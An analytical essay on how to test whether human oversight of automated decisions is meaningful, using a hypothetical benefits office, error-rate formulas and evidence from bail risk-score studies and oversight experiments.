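# When Human Oversight of Automated Decisions Counts as Meaningful: Separate Tests for Error Correction, Accountability and Dignity

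## Why the test of meaningful oversight depends on its purpose

Human oversight of automated decisions means assigning a person to check what a computer system decides about other people. Public offices use such systems to assess benefit claims and look for fraud, banks to score borrowers, and employers to screen applicants. Laws and codes of ethics often require a human overseer for these systems, and they often add that the oversight must be "meaningful" or "effective". Either word rules out an overseer who is present but does nothing useful. Lawyers, engineers and philosophers disagree about what else meaningful oversight requires, in good part because they want the overseer for different reasons.

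### Automated decisions, overseers and oversight on paper

An automated decision is a decision about a person that a computer system makes or in effect settles. Many systems only recommend, and leave the last step to an official. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which supervises how EU institutions handle personal data, considers such a process to be in effect automated if the official accepts the recommendation mainly because a machine produced it (*Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making*, 2025). The EDPS gives the example of a tool that police in Durham, England, deployed in 2017 to estimate the risk that a suspect would reoffend. Officers had the final say on custody or rehabilitation, but frequently followed the tool's recommendation. In *Liable, but Not in Control?*, Wagner calls it "quasi-automation" when a human merely rubber-stamps an otherwise fully automated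 process.

An overseer is the human whom an organisation assigns to check, approve, change or stop a system's decisions. In *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, Baum and Laux (2026) separate two positions an overseer can hold. At a gate, no decision takes effect until the human acts. At a switch, decisions take effect by default, but the human can step in. Baum and Laux reserve the word "oversight" for the switch, but one person can hold both positions, so it is more convenient to use the word for both. Neither position guarantees meaningful oversight. For example, a person at a gate who clicks "approve" on every decision without judgement is not overseeing the system.

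Oversight is nominal when it exists on paper but does not serve its purpose. The EDPS describes two cases from social administration. Between 2014 and 2019, Poland's public employment service used an algorithm to sort jobseekers into three categories, which determined how much support each would receive. Client advisers had the formal power to change the category, but they had heavy workloads, too little training and no clear guidance on when to use that power, and some local managers discouraged or forbade its use. In Australia, the Robodebt scheme (2016 to 2019) compared tax records with the income that welfare recipients had reported, and a mismatch often led to a debt notice. Staff had a formal duty to review the notices, but managers rewarded volume over accuracy, and many employees let notices through without a proper review. The two failures had different causes. The Polish advisers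 often could not use their power in practice, while the Australian staff had, at least in theory, both the power and the understanding to override the system, but their targets discouraged them from doing so.

### The benefits office

An invented case helps compare the reasons for having an overseer. A benefits office's computer system decides 1,000 claims a month, 900 rightly and 100 wrongly. A wrong decision is one that the rules and the true facts of the claim do not support. Some wrong decisions refuse people who qualify, and others pay people who do not. One caseworker sees every decision and may confirm or change it. The caseworker does not know which 100 are wrong and, working about 160 hours a month with no other duties, would have a little under ten minutes for each claim.

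Suppose the caseworker confirms all 1,000 decisions. For a manager who wanted errors caught, the review achieved nothing, since 100 wrong decisions went out, as many as would have gone out without a caseworker. A tribunal that wants an official to answer for each refusal might be more satisfied, provided the caseworker had read the files, understood them and been free to reject the system's result. A claimant who complains that nobody listened would want to know whether the caseworker considered what the claimant had written on the form and was willing to let it change the decision. Nobody can tell from the 1,000 confirmations alone whether this oversight was meaningful.

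Michigan's unemployment insurance agency used a fraud detection system called MIDAS, which charged people with fraud and began to take money from their wages and tax refunds with no human involvement. Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023), in *Humans in the Loop*, report that a later audit found an error rate of 93 per cent in these cases, compared with 44 per cent where a human had reviewed the case. The reviewers seem to have greatly improved accuracy, although the two groups of cases may have differed in other ways. But the error rates do not show whether anyone could answer for an accusation or had listened to the person accused.

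### Davidovic's argument

The philosopher Jovana Davidovic argues, roughly, that nobody can say what "meaningful human control" consists in, or whether a given office has it, without first stating the problem it is meant to solve. The phrase comes from the debate on autonomous weapons and has since spread to other uses of AI. Davidovic reasons that people ask for human control because they expect it to solve a problem, but the problems differ, and an arrangement that solves one may fail to solve another. Davidovic also complains that most writing on the subject discusses who should exercise control and when, but not why.

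Official definitions partly support the complaint. The EDPS defines "meaningful" oversight as active involvement that improves the quality of a system's decisions, and "effective" oversight as involvement that prevents or mitigates harm, promotes fairness and enhances, among other things, accountability. These two definitions cover several aims, and an overseer might serve one and neglect the rest.

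Davidovic distinguishes five purposes of human oversight: safety and precision; responsibility and accountability; morality and dignity; democratic engagement and consent; and institutional stability. On this account, the purpose determines what kind of explanation the human needs and where the human belongs in the life of the system, from its design and purchase through its deployment to its effects on people.

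If the purpose is safety, the human should be placed wherever they reduce mistakes most, and only evidence can settle where that is. In the benefits office, the caseworker might do more good by testing the system on old claims than by looking at new ones. The explanation can be limited, since some users need to know only the common ways the system fails to judge when to distrust it. If the purpose is responsibility, the human can be placed more freely, and even an arbitrary assignment can work as long as it is clear. However, the explanation has to be good enough for the responsible person to form a justified belief about the output. If the purpose is dignity, the human should be closer to the end of the process. For weapons, Davidovic writes, most accounts of dignity require a human as the final link before the killing, and similar reasons may apply to medical decisions or social services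 even where accuracy is not at stake.

Democratic engagement shifts part of the control from officials to the people a system affects, who must understand enough about the system to consent, object or challenge a particular result. Institutional stability differs from the other purposes because the appearance of control may be enough to achieve it. Davidovic gives the example of an autonomous vehicle that keeps a human back-up who no longer makes a statistical difference to safety, because pedestrians trust the vehicle more with a human there.

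The argument depends on the claim that one arrangement may solve one problem and leave another. *What’s Wrong with Wanting a “Human in the Loop”?* (Davidovic, 2022) supports this claim with examples, the best of which comes from weapons testing, where developers test systems with operators in place. The operators might keep distrusting correct identifications of a target whenever something that resembles a school bus appears next to it. If the developers remove the misleading information from the screen, the operators then accept the right answer. Similarly, the caseworker in the benefits office might tend to reverse correct decisions when the screen shows that a claimant has moved house several times. If the office hides the old addresses, fewer right decisions turn into wrong ones, so accuracy clearly improves. It is much less clear that the caseworker has more control than before or is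 a fairer target for blame, since the office has arranged the screen to produce agreement.

Someone has to state the purposes of human oversight before anyone can specify what it requires. Davidovic accepts that a single demand for human control may have several purposes, and the argument does not show that these always conflict or that each needs its own overseer.

### Nine roles for a human in the loop

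Crootof and colleagues, three US law professors, reach a similar conclusion by looking at regulation. They ask why a lawmaker might want a "human in the loop", meaning an individual involved in a particular algorithmic decision, and identify nine roles for that person.

| Role | What the human is there to do | A caseworker in this role |
|---|---|---|
| Corrective | Improve results by fixing factual mistakes, fitting decisions to unusual circumstances or countering bias | Changes a refusal that rests on a misread payslip |
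| Resilience | Take over or stop the system when it breaks down | Halts all letters after a faulty update |
| Justificatory | Give reasons that make a decision more legitimate | Explains to a claimant why the claim failed |
| Dignitary | Protect the dignity of the people affected | Hears a claimant out before refusing |
| Accountability | Bear liability or censure | Defends a refusal before a tribunal |
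| Stand-in | Serve as proof that somebody has done something about automation | Features in the office's publicity |
| Friction | Slow the process down | Holds up each letter by reading the file |
| Warm body | Keep a human job in existence | Stays on the payroll |
| Interface | Link the system to its users | Types in the claimant's answers and reads out the result |

The list is illustrative, and one person may fill several of the roles at once. Crootof and colleagues conclude from it that if nobody knows what the human is meant to do, nobody can assess whether the human improves the system or whether the rule requiring a human has worked. This is because the roles require different abilities. Someone who corrects errors must be able to change the result. Someone who gives reasons needs insight into how the result came about, but need not be able to change it. Someone whose job is to absorb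 blame may need no power at all. Counting overrides would therefore be the wrong way to test someone whose job is to give reasons, because that job does not require the power to override.

The human's official role may also differ from the real one. Crootof and colleagues remark that people who want to protect their jobs often argue that the machine needs someone to correct its errors. In *Humanwashing*, Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) similarly criticize developers and commentators who use the phrase "human in the loop" to reassure the public without offering evidence that the human has any effect. They propose asking what effect the human has, or is claimed to have, and whether any work supports the claim. Those questions presuppose a stated purpose, because without one it is unclear which effect to look for.

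### Why error correction, accountability and dignity

Error correction, accountability and dignity recur in arguments about oversight. All three appear in both lists, and Davidovic observes that arguments for human control of weapons usually focus on safety, precision, responsibility and dignity. Unlike with most of the other purposes, a person can hold the overseer's post and still fail to achieve error correction, accountability or dignity. A test of whether oversight is meaningful is useful only where such failure is possible.

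Employing a caseworker is enough to preserve a job. The stand-in role and institutional stability need only the appearance of oversight, so nominal oversight can fully serve them. Slowing a process down does not particularly require a human, since a compulsory waiting period would also do it. A human who serves as an interface helps people use a system but need not oversee it. Resilience does require oversight, but stopping a system that has broken down prevents many errors at once, so it can be treated as error correction. Democratic engagement gives control to the people affected. It requires an overseer to respond properly to their challenges, which accountability and dignity already cover.

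Giving reasons is harder to assign to a single purpose. It is part of accountability, a relation in which someone must explain a decision to a body that can question, judge and sanction them. Davidovic uses "accountability" more narrowly in some passages, to mean knowing why a system decided one way and not another, and notes that software can sometimes supply this knowledge. But a tribunal cannot cross-examine or reprimand software. A claimant may also want reasons as a matter of respect, and to that extent giving reasons bears on dignity.

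### The general form of a purpose-specific test

A purpose-specific test is a criterion of meaningful oversight that someone derives from one stated aim of having the overseer. Whatever the aim, such a test has five parts:

1. The aim, or what the overseer is there to achieve.
2. The property that the aim requires.
3. The bearer, that is, the person or arrangement that must have the property.
4. The evidence that would show that the bearer has it.
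5. The counterfeit, or how an office could produce the evidence without the property.

The friction role is a simple example. Suppose the benefits office wants to slow refusals down so that none reaches a claimant within 48 hours of the application, which leaves time for late documents to arrive. The required property is this delay, and its bearer is the process as a whole, so a timer could replace the caseworker. The evidence is the dates on the applications and the letters. An office could fake it by sending the refusal at once and printing a later date on it.

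The tests for error correction, accountability and dignity have the same structure, but their evidence is less straightforward. The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026), a self-assessment tool for EU institutions, lists items an office might collect, such as error detection rates, override frequency, a maximum workload per shift, and a formal mechanism that lets operators halt a system without risk of reprisal. These items are evidence of different properties. Workload limits help show whether an overseer has time to think, and protection from reprisal helps show whether the overseer has authority, meaning the recognised power to change or refuse a decision without penalty or special permission.

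Override frequency is particularly easy to misread. An overseer overrides the system by replacing its decision with a different one, so an override rate of 5 per cent in the benefits office means 50 changed decisions a month. If the caseworker changed 50 of the 100 wrong decisions to right ones, 50 wrong decisions remain. If the caseworker instead changed 50 of the 900 right decisions to wrong ones, the number of wrong decisions rises to 150. A manager who wants the oversight to look active can produce the same rate by setting a quota, whether the overrides correct errors or add them.

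A low figure is also hard to interpret. Baum and Laux point out that an overseer who watches carefully and leaves a sound decision alone has no causal effect on it, but may still be overseeing well because they would have stopped a defective one. In a month without errors, this overseer produces the same record of confirmations as someone who never opened a file. To tell the two apart, an office has to find out what the overseer would have done if there had been errors. One method in the EDPS's checklist is to plant anomalies, where this harms nobody, and record how accurately and quickly operators respond.

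Most of the relevant properties also come in degrees. For example, a caseworker can know more or less about a claim and have more or less freedom to depart from the system's result. A usable test therefore also needs a threshold, and the purpose of the oversight rarely determines one by itself.

### The view that one set of conditions is enough

Not everyone accepts that separate aims need separate tests. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, agree that effectiveness depends on the objective. They take the main objective to be mitigating risk and derive from it four conditions on an overseer's power, knowledge, self-control and intentions. They see no inherent conflict, at first sight, between these conditions and other objectives such as accuracy or accountability, and they expect the conditions to serve some of those objectives too,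 including moral responsibility. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, also propose general conditions, "tracking" and "tracing", which they develop for weapons and mean to extend to other kinds of autonomous systems.

Another approach gives oversight a single, broad aim. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) measure oversight by how much it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. Because they count degrading and unfair outcomes among the risks of AI, harm reduction could cover much of what others say about dignity.

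The view that one list of conditions can define meaningful oversight has some merit. An overseer who knows nothing about a case, or can do nothing about it, fails at nearly any purpose oversight might have. Gaube and colleagues warn that an office creates an illusion of control when it gives people responsibility without the agency to prevent harm. This is both bad for the claimant and unfair to the caseworker. One list would also be easier to write into law and to audit than three. Defenders of a single list can accept that people want oversight for different reasons, but they need to show that a caseworker who meets every condition on it will not fail at any of those purposes.

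## Testing oversight meant to catch errors

Oversight meant to catch errors is meaningful if fewer errors, or less harmful ones, reach people than would without the overseer. A list of what an overseer needs can help explain why oversight fails, but testing whether it works requires counting both the wrong decisions the overseer corrects and the right decisions the overseer replaces with wrong ones.

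### Four conditions on the overseer

Sterz and colleagues derive four conditions for effective oversight from what a person needs to avert a risk. Some available action must avert it, and the person must know about that action, be able to carry it out and want to do so. On their account, an overseer is effective if and only if all four conditions hold, which they also express as moral responsibility plus fitting intentions.

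| Condition | What the overseer needs | How the caseworker could lack it |
|---|---|---|
| Causal power | The power to make a sufficient difference to the relevant part of the world | The "change" button works, but another department restores the system's result overnight |
| Epistemic access | Sufficient knowledge of the decision situation | The screen shows the result without the claimant's payslips |
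| Self-control | The ability to choose any available course of action and follow through with it | Fatigue after 50 files makes it impossible to concentrate |
| Fitting intentions | Intentions that suit the role | The caseworker cares more about the monthly target than about finding mistakes |

Sterz and colleagues deliberately leave competence off the list. Being competent at a task means, roughly, knowing what to do and being able to do it. Competence therefore makes it easier for a caseworker to gain and keep epistemic access, stay in control and use their power well, and a caseworker who lacks it may be unable to meet the conditions at all. Because competence works through the other conditions, listing it separately would count it twice.

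However, the phrase "sufficient knowledge" covers nearly everything that is difficult about checking a benefit claim. Sterz and colleagues deliberately leave "sufficient" vague because some contexts demand more than others, and they define an effective overseer as one who is effective enough for the context. An office can check directly whether the caseworker has a working button and a manageable workload, but it can hardly tell whether the caseworker knows enough to catch errors until it looks at how many the caseworker catches.

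The four conditions are more useful for diagnosing why oversight fails. A caseworker who catches only 10 of 100 errors may lack any of them, and each calls for a different remedy. Training will not help a caseworker whose changes never take effect, nor will a better screen help one who is trying to meet a target.

Automation bias, the tendency to rely on a system's output instead of looking for information and weighing it, is a common way to lose epistemic access. Sterz and colleagues note that this bias is especially likely when the system performs well, because attending to other work is then rational. A long run without bad consequences can lead to what the psychologists Parasuraman and Manzey called "learned carelessness". For example, a caseworker whose last 200 confirmations brought no complaints may only skim the next file.

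### Handover, error detection and synergy

Gaube and colleagues measure oversight by how much it reduces harm, and they describe three increasingly demanding ways it can do so. In handover, a human takes over when the system fails or reaches its limits. In error detection, a human identifies inadequate behaviour and decides whether to override it. In synergy, the human corrects errors and leaves sound outputs alone well enough that human and system together do better than either would alone.

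A benefits office could test handover by simulating a breakdown and checking whether the caseworker stops the letters. To test error detection, it has to compare the decisions that go out with those the system would have sent alone. To test full synergy, it also has to compare them with the decisions a caseworker makes without the system.

Gaube and colleagues also divide oversight into layers. Real-time oversight corrects or stops individual outputs and is the caseworker's job. Systemic oversight looks for patterns across many cases and changes the system or the way people work with it. Compliance oversight enforces legal and contractual duties. One person may work in several layers and pass information between them.

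The layers of oversight affect who should be tested. Suppose 40 of the office's 100 monthly errors arise because the system misreads one format of payslip. A developer who notices this can remove all 40 without changing any correct decisions, which a caseworker reviewing files is unlikely to match. A caseworker who reports the pattern may deserve some of the credit, even if their own overrides do no good overall. An office that evaluates only the caseworker's overrides would miss this contribution.

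### The net effect on the error rate

For oversight of single decisions, the net effect depends on three quantities. Let *e* be the system's error rate. Let *c* be the catch rate, the share of the system's wrong decisions that the overseer puts right, and let *s* be the wrongful reversal rate, the share of its right decisions that the overseer changes to wrong ones. Out of *N* decisions the system gets *eN* wrong, and the overseer's corrections remove *ecN* errors. The system gets (1 − *e*)*N* right, and the overseer's mistakes add (1 − *e*)*sN* errors. Dividing by *N* gives the fall in the error rate:

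*e·c* − (1 − *e*)*·s*

The overseer passes the test if this figure is above zero.

Suppose a hasty caseworker in the benefits office catches 40 of the 100 wrong decisions but also reverses 45 of the 900 right ones. Then *c* is 0.40 and *s* is 0.05, so the net effect is 0.040 − 0.045 = −0.005. The review has increased the number of wrong decisions from 100 to 105. A careful caseworker who also catches 40 but reverses only 18 right decisions has an *s* of 0.02. The net effect is then 0.040 − 0.018 = 0.022, and 78 wrong decisions remain.

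The hasty caseworker leaves 95 per cent of right decisions alone, which sounds respectable. It is not good enough, because right decisions outnumber wrong ones by nine to one. The overseer breaks even when

*c* / *s* = (1 − *e*) / *e*

so at an error rate of 10 per cent the catch rate must be more than 9 times the wrongful reversal rate. The hasty caseworker's ratio is 8 and the careful one's is 20.

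At an error rate of 1 per cent, the required ratio rises to 99. If the office improved its system until only 10 decisions in 1,000 were wrong, and the careful caseworker's rates stayed the same, the caseworker would correct 4 errors and wrongly change about 20 correct decisions. The office would then issue about 26 wrong decisions, compared with 10 without the caseworker. The rates might well change, since the remaining errors could be harder to spot and people tend to relax when a system is reliable. But oversight that was meaningful when the office introduced it can stop being meaningful after an upgrade, even if the caseworker performs as well as before.

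The office could make oversight easier by sending the caseworker only doubtful claims. If a screening tool picks 200 claims, of which 60 are wrong, the error rate in the pile is 30 per cent and the required ratio falls to about 2.3. Even the hasty caseworker would then do some good, catching 24 errors and overturning 7 correct decisions, which leaves 83 errors overall. The caseworker would also have 48 minutes for each file instead of fewer than ten.

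Override counts alone don't show any of this. The hasty caseworker, who is the worse overseer, overrides the system 85 times, while the careful one overrides it 58 times.

More than half of the overrides must be right. The hasty caseworker is right in 47 per cent of overrides and the careful one in 69 per cent. Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, call this condition "Human Correction". It holds if the algorithm is more likely to be wrong than right when the final decision sides with the human against it. They prove that, if the algorithm is more accurate than the human and the final decision always follows a verdict the two share, Human Correction is necessary and sufficient for the combination to beat either alone.

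Both the proof and the formula assume that a decision has only two possible values, such as "pay" and "refuse". If the system also calculates an amount, a caseworker can replace one wrong figure with another, so the office has to measure how far off each figure is.

### Errors that do unequal harm

Counting errors treats a family left without money as no worse than an undeserved payment. To correct for this, let *m* be the average harm of the errors the overseer catches and *r* the average harm of the errors the overseer adds. The net reduction in harm per decision is then

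*e·c·m* − (1 − *e*)*·s·r*

and the ratio of *c* to *s* that breaks even becomes (1 − *e*)/*e* multiplied by *r*/*m*.

Suppose a wrong payment does one unit of harm and a wrong refusal does five. If the hasty caseworker's 40 catches are all wrong refusals, and the 45 wrongful reversals all turn proper refusals into payments, the caseworker removes 200 units of harm and adds 45. The oversight is worth having even though it increases the number of errors. If the careful caseworker catches 40 wrong payments and turns 18 proper payments into refusals, the oversight reduces the number of errors but increases the harm, because it removes 40 units and adds 90.

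No experiment can settle how much weight each of the two kinds of error should get. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in a review of research on AI and judges in *Man and Machine*, similarly regard the risk level at which a court should treat a defendant as dangerous as a normative choice. An evaluator can still show how much the results depend on the weights. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, compare ways of deciding across a range of relative weights, so that readers with different values can see which performs best under the weights they favor.

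### Making a difference and being ready to make one

As Baum and Laux point out, even a good overseer has no effect on sound decisions. In a month without errors, *e* is zero and the formula reduces to −*s*, so the best possible score is zero. The office would still want to know whether the caseworker would have corrected a wrong decision and left a right one alone. These two conditionals resemble the ones the philosopher Robert Nozick used to define knowledge. The rates *c* and *s* describe the caseworker's readiness to act in these ways, and counterfactual impact is what that readiness produces at a particular error rate.

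The distinction matters most for rare breakdowns. Suppose that once in ten years a faulty update makes the system wrong about 900 extra claims in a single month. A caseworker who never overrides anything in ordinary months, but would notice the update at once and stop the letters, prevents an average of 7.5 errors a month over the decade. The caseworker makes no difference in the other 119 months, so anyone judging by recent impact would remove a useful overseer.

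But a reviewer who confirms every decision can also claim to be ready for an emergency, so an office should accept readiness in place of impact only after testing that readiness, for example with an unannounced drill. The office should also ask how likely the emergency is, because readiness for a failure that will almost certainly never happen does not make up for 45 spoiled decisions a month.

### Sensitivity and threshold

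Catch rates and wrongful reversal rates tend to rise together, because a more suspicious caseworker changes more decisions, both wrong and right. Signal detection theory, a standard psychological model of how people find signals among noise, distinguishes between the ability to tell wrong decisions from right ones and the willingness to act on a suspicion.

In this model, each file looks more or less suspect to the overseer. Wrong decisions look more suspect on average, but the two groups overlap. Sensitivity is the distance between the two averages, measured in standard deviations. The threshold, or criterion, is how suspect a file must look before the overseer changes the decision. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), a paper on testing how well people work with AI, applies the usual formulas to people who check AI output. With *z* as the function that turns a proportion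 into the matching point on a normal curve, they are:

sensitivity = *z*(*c*) − *z*(*s*)

threshold = −½ [*z*(*c*) + *z*(*s*)]

The hasty caseworker has a sensitivity of about 1.39 and a threshold of 0.95. The careful caseworker has a sensitivity of 1.80 and a threshold of 1.15, so they are better at telling wrong decisions from right ones and need stronger evidence of an error before reversing a decision. Someone who reversed decisions at random would have equal catch and wrongful reversal rates, and therefore a sensitivity of zero.

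The best threshold for overriding a decision depends on the error rate, *e*, and on how bad each kind of error is. If all errors are equally bad, an overseer should override only when the evidence in the file is at least (1 − *e*)/*e* times as likely for a wrong decision as for a right one. In the benefits office, that ratio is nine, but the hasty caseworker's threshold is below four. If the same person, with no more skill, waited for stronger evidence, the model predicts about 19 catches, half as many as before, and 10 wrongful reversals. About 91 errors would then remain instead of 105.

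At an error rate of 1 per cent, a careful caseworker using the ideal threshold would override less than one claim a month. Their record would look like that of a caseworker who never opens a file, and their reviews would do almost as little good.

Separating sensitivity from the threshold also helps an office choose a remedy. Gaube and colleagues say monitoring depends on whether the relevant information is available and whether overseers notice it and interpret it correctly. Improving these mostly raises sensitivity, while the threshold responds more to incentives. For example, Sterz and colleagues point out that overseers who must file a report after every override may let errors through when they doubt they could justify a change.

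A recommendation can make some decisions riskier for the person making them. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright studied a natural experiment in which bail judges received recommendations in some cases but not in others. Lenient recommendations increased lenient decisions in marginal cases by 30 to 40 per cent, which Albright considers consistent with recommendations changing how much judges stand to lose from certain decisions. A judge who releases someone against advice may expect more blame if something goes wrong.

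Automation bias can lower a reviewer's sensitivity to errors or raise their threshold for overriding the system. A caseworker who has stopped reading the payslips has lost sensitivity, while one who reads them, sees a mistake and still defers to the computer has too high a threshold. Telling caseworkers to trust the system less lowers the threshold, but those who have not read the file will only make more overrides at random.

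### Ways to measure an overseer's accuracy

Calculating any of these rates requires knowing which decisions were wrong. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) raises this difficulty for judging whether human decisions are biased, which requires knowing the true outcome. In the benefits office, specialists could identify wrong decisions by fully investigating a random sample of claims. Appeals are a poor substitute, because people who receive money by mistake rarely appeal.

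If the office keeps the system's original decisions, it can measure the net effect by having specialists re-examine only the careful caseworker's 58 overrides, not all 1,000 claims. Confirming a decision doesn't change it, so the change in the number of errors is the number of wrongful reversals minus the number of catches. To find the catch rate, the specialists would also have to sample the confirmed decisions, because these include the errors the caseworker missed.

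Planted errors, a method from the EDPS's checklist, measure readiness more directly. The office slips old claims with known mistakes into the caseworker's queue and counts the corrections. It must also add old claims that were decided correctly, or a caseworker who reverses everything will score 100 per cent. A small test gives an imprecise result. If the caseworker catches 4 of 10 planted errors, the true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere between about 12 and 74 per cent. This method is also the easiest to fake. If an office plants obvious mistakes or tells staff the day of the test, the catch rate will be a poor measure of their ordinary work.

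Another method is to record the caseworker's judgement before the system's output appears. Campagner and colleagues used data of this kind from seven studies of clinicians, who first made a diagnosis unaided, then saw the AI's output and then made a final decision. In one of the studies, 12 radiologists classified 120 knee scans in this way. Comparing the three judgements with the truth gives eight possible patterns, of which these five say most about an overseer:

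| Overseer's first view | System | Final decision | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Wrong | Right | The overseer corrected the system |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | The overseer had the right answer and gave way |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Neither found the right answer |
| Wrong | Right | Right | The system corrected the overseer |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | The overseer spoiled a right decision |

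An ordinary audit cannot distinguish an overseer who saw a problem but deferred to the system from one who never saw it, since both approved a wrong decision. Asking overseers for their own judgement before they see the system's output reveals the difference. However, Sterz and colleagues recommend early judgement to keep that output from influencing the overseer's view of a case, so a caseworker who judges first may do better in the test than on a normal day.

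Randomly choosing which claims the caseworker reviews gives the strongest evidence of whether the review changes the error rate. The office could send a random half of the claims to the caseworker, let the system decide the rest alone, and compare the error rates. Random assignment makes the two groups alike on average, so a difference too large to be explained by chance is due to the caseworker. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the careful caseworker's improvement from 100 to 78 errors per 1,000, the office would need more than 5,000 claims, or about five months of work. During that time, half of its claimants would go without a review.

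Without random assignment, even a large difference in error rates is hard to interpret. Fraud accusations from Michigan's MIDAS system were wrong 93 per cent of the time without human review and 44 per cent of the time with it. But nobody assigned cases to review at random, and the reviewed ones may have had better evidence of fraud. If the system was wrong in only 44 per cent of those cases before review, the reviewers may have caught no errors. If it was wrong in 93 per cent of them, and the reviewers let every true accusation stand, they must have thrown out about 875 of every 930 false ones to bring the rate down to 44 per cent. The audit figures are therefore consistent with a catch rate of either zero or 94 per cent. They also don't measure how often reviewers wrongly dismissed real fraud.

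### People and AI compared with either alone

Many experiments have measured how accurately people decide with the help of AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, used AI agents to gather 1,955 results from 420 papers on people working with generative AI. On average, people with AI outperformed people alone by 0.53 standard deviations. But in the 171 results from experiments that also tested the AI alone, people with AI did worse on average than whichever performed better alone, the people or the AI, by 0.35 standard deviations.

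An earlier meta-analysis, mostly of older kinds of AI, had a similar result. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) found that people and AI together performed on average 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the two alone. Combining them improved performance when people were better than the AI and reduced it when the AI was better. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) reports these effects from the meta-analysis as a gain of 0.46 and a loss of 0.54.

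Both averages can be true. Suppose the caseworker in the benefits office would get 150 of the 1,000 claims wrong without the system. The hasty caseworker's 105 errors are far fewer than that, but still more than the system's 100. A manager who compares the office's results with those from before the system arrived will think the arrangement a success. To test the overseer, the manager must compare them with the results of the system alone.

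These averages are only a rough guide to oversight. In many of the experiments, people used AI to write or create something, not to check its decisions. The averages also compare the human and AI together with whichever did better alone. That was sometimes the human, whereas an overseer only has to improve on the system. The results vary widely, and Vaccaro and colleagues warn that their averages imply little about any particular application. Still, if an office's system is more accurate than its staff, the office has no good reason to assume that staff review will reduce errors.

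People can become less likely to correct an AI when it is much more accurate than they are, an effect that Campagner and colleagues call a "dominance trap" in their clinical studies. They also found that a team can do better than either member despite automation bias, if the person and the AI tend to make different mistakes. This favours overseers who have information that the system lacks. A caseworker who reads only the same form fields as the system will probably miss many of the same errors, but one who can telephone the claimant may catch them. Vaccaro and colleagues likewise found better results where people and AI divided the task, although they treat this as a hypothesis for further experiments.

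### Judges and risk scores

Bail hearings have produced some of the best field evidence on oversight, because courts keep records and some have tested their risk-scoring tools. These tools estimate how likely a defendant is to miss court or commit a crime if released, and they give a recommendation that the judge may follow or reject. Judges often reject it. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude from their review that the tools have had at most modest effects on decisions, and that there is little sign of judges relying on them too much.

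The first randomised field trial took place in Dane County, Wisconsin, from mid-2017 to the end of 2019. In a random half of first hearings, the court official in charge saw the score and recommendation of a tool called the Public Safety Assessment. Danser, Greiner and colleagues (2024) report in *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* that decisions moved modestly towards the recommendations but outcomes did not change. New criminal activity followed in 28 per cent of cases with the tool and 27 per cent without it, a difference that was not statistically significant.

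Ben-Michael and colleagues analysed interim data on 1,891 of the cases. Officials' decisions differed from the recommendation in about 30 per cent of cases when the officials had not seen it, and in about 25 per cent when they had. Their error rate was the same either way.

The trial randomised whether humans had help from the system. A test of oversight must instead compare the system with a human to the system alone, and the system never decided bail alone in Dane County. Also, when a court sets cash bail, nobody can observe what the defendant would have done without it, which is known as the selective labels problem. Ben-Michael and colleagues dealt with both problems by calculating the best and worst results that could have come from following every recommendation. They found that following every recommendation would have been less accurate than the officials' decisions, chiefly because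 it would have imposed cash bail on more people who would have committed no offence.

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) found the opposite in another US city. Because cases reached judges more or less at random, the study could compare each judge's record with what the algorithm would have achieved by releasing the same share of defendants. Holding that share fixed separates skill from leniency, much as signal detection separates sensitivity from the threshold.

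The judges' overrides raised the rate of missed court dates and new arrests by 2.4 percentage points on average, an increase of 15 per cent. Ninety per cent of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and nearly 70 per cent did no better than if they had chosen at random. The other 10 per cent did better than the algorithm, but Dyevre and Shahvaroughi say this group is very small because the sample had only 62 judges.

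This study also provides the best evidence against counting overrides. *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions* (2024), a summary from the US National Bureau of Economic Research, reports that judges overrode 12 per cent of the algorithm's recommendations to release and 54 per cent of its recommendations to detain. Angelova and colleagues found that skilled and unskilled judges overrode at similar rates and for defendants who looked similar on paper. The two groups differed in how they used information that the algorithm did not have. Unskilled judges gave too much weight to weak evidence such as an out-of-state address, and detained more low-risk defendants after hearing an unrelated case of serious violence.

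Override rates can also change with little effect on accuracy. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024) later found in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* that judges facing re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain just before the vote, but misconduct rates hardly changed.

The two bail studies used different methods, so their results are not strictly comparable, but they need not conflict. Danser and colleagues suspect that the Wisconsin tool was poor at telling high-risk defendants from low-risk ones, and a weak system is easier to improve on. A third court could not learn from either result whether its own judges reduce errors, and would have to measure them against the system it uses.

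### Whether overseers prevent discrimination

Lawmakers often want overseers to catch unfair decisions as well as inaccurate ones, but experiments have produced conflicting results on whether they catch the unfair ones. In *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026), recruiters chose from candidates suggested by an AI. Their choices scored 0.791 on a measure of gender fairness where higher is better, while the AI's recommendations alone scored at most 0.699. By contrast, *BiasLab* (2026) cites an experiment in which people chose evenly across racial groups when they worked alone, but followed a racially biased AI's preferences up to 90 per cent of the time.

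Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues ran a larger experiment for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, reported in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*. They asked 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany to choose one applicant for a job or loan from each of 12 pairs. A randomly selected third decided alone. Another third had advice from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and the rest had advice from a "generic" AI that strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The researchers told participants that relying on the generic AI might lead them to discriminate.

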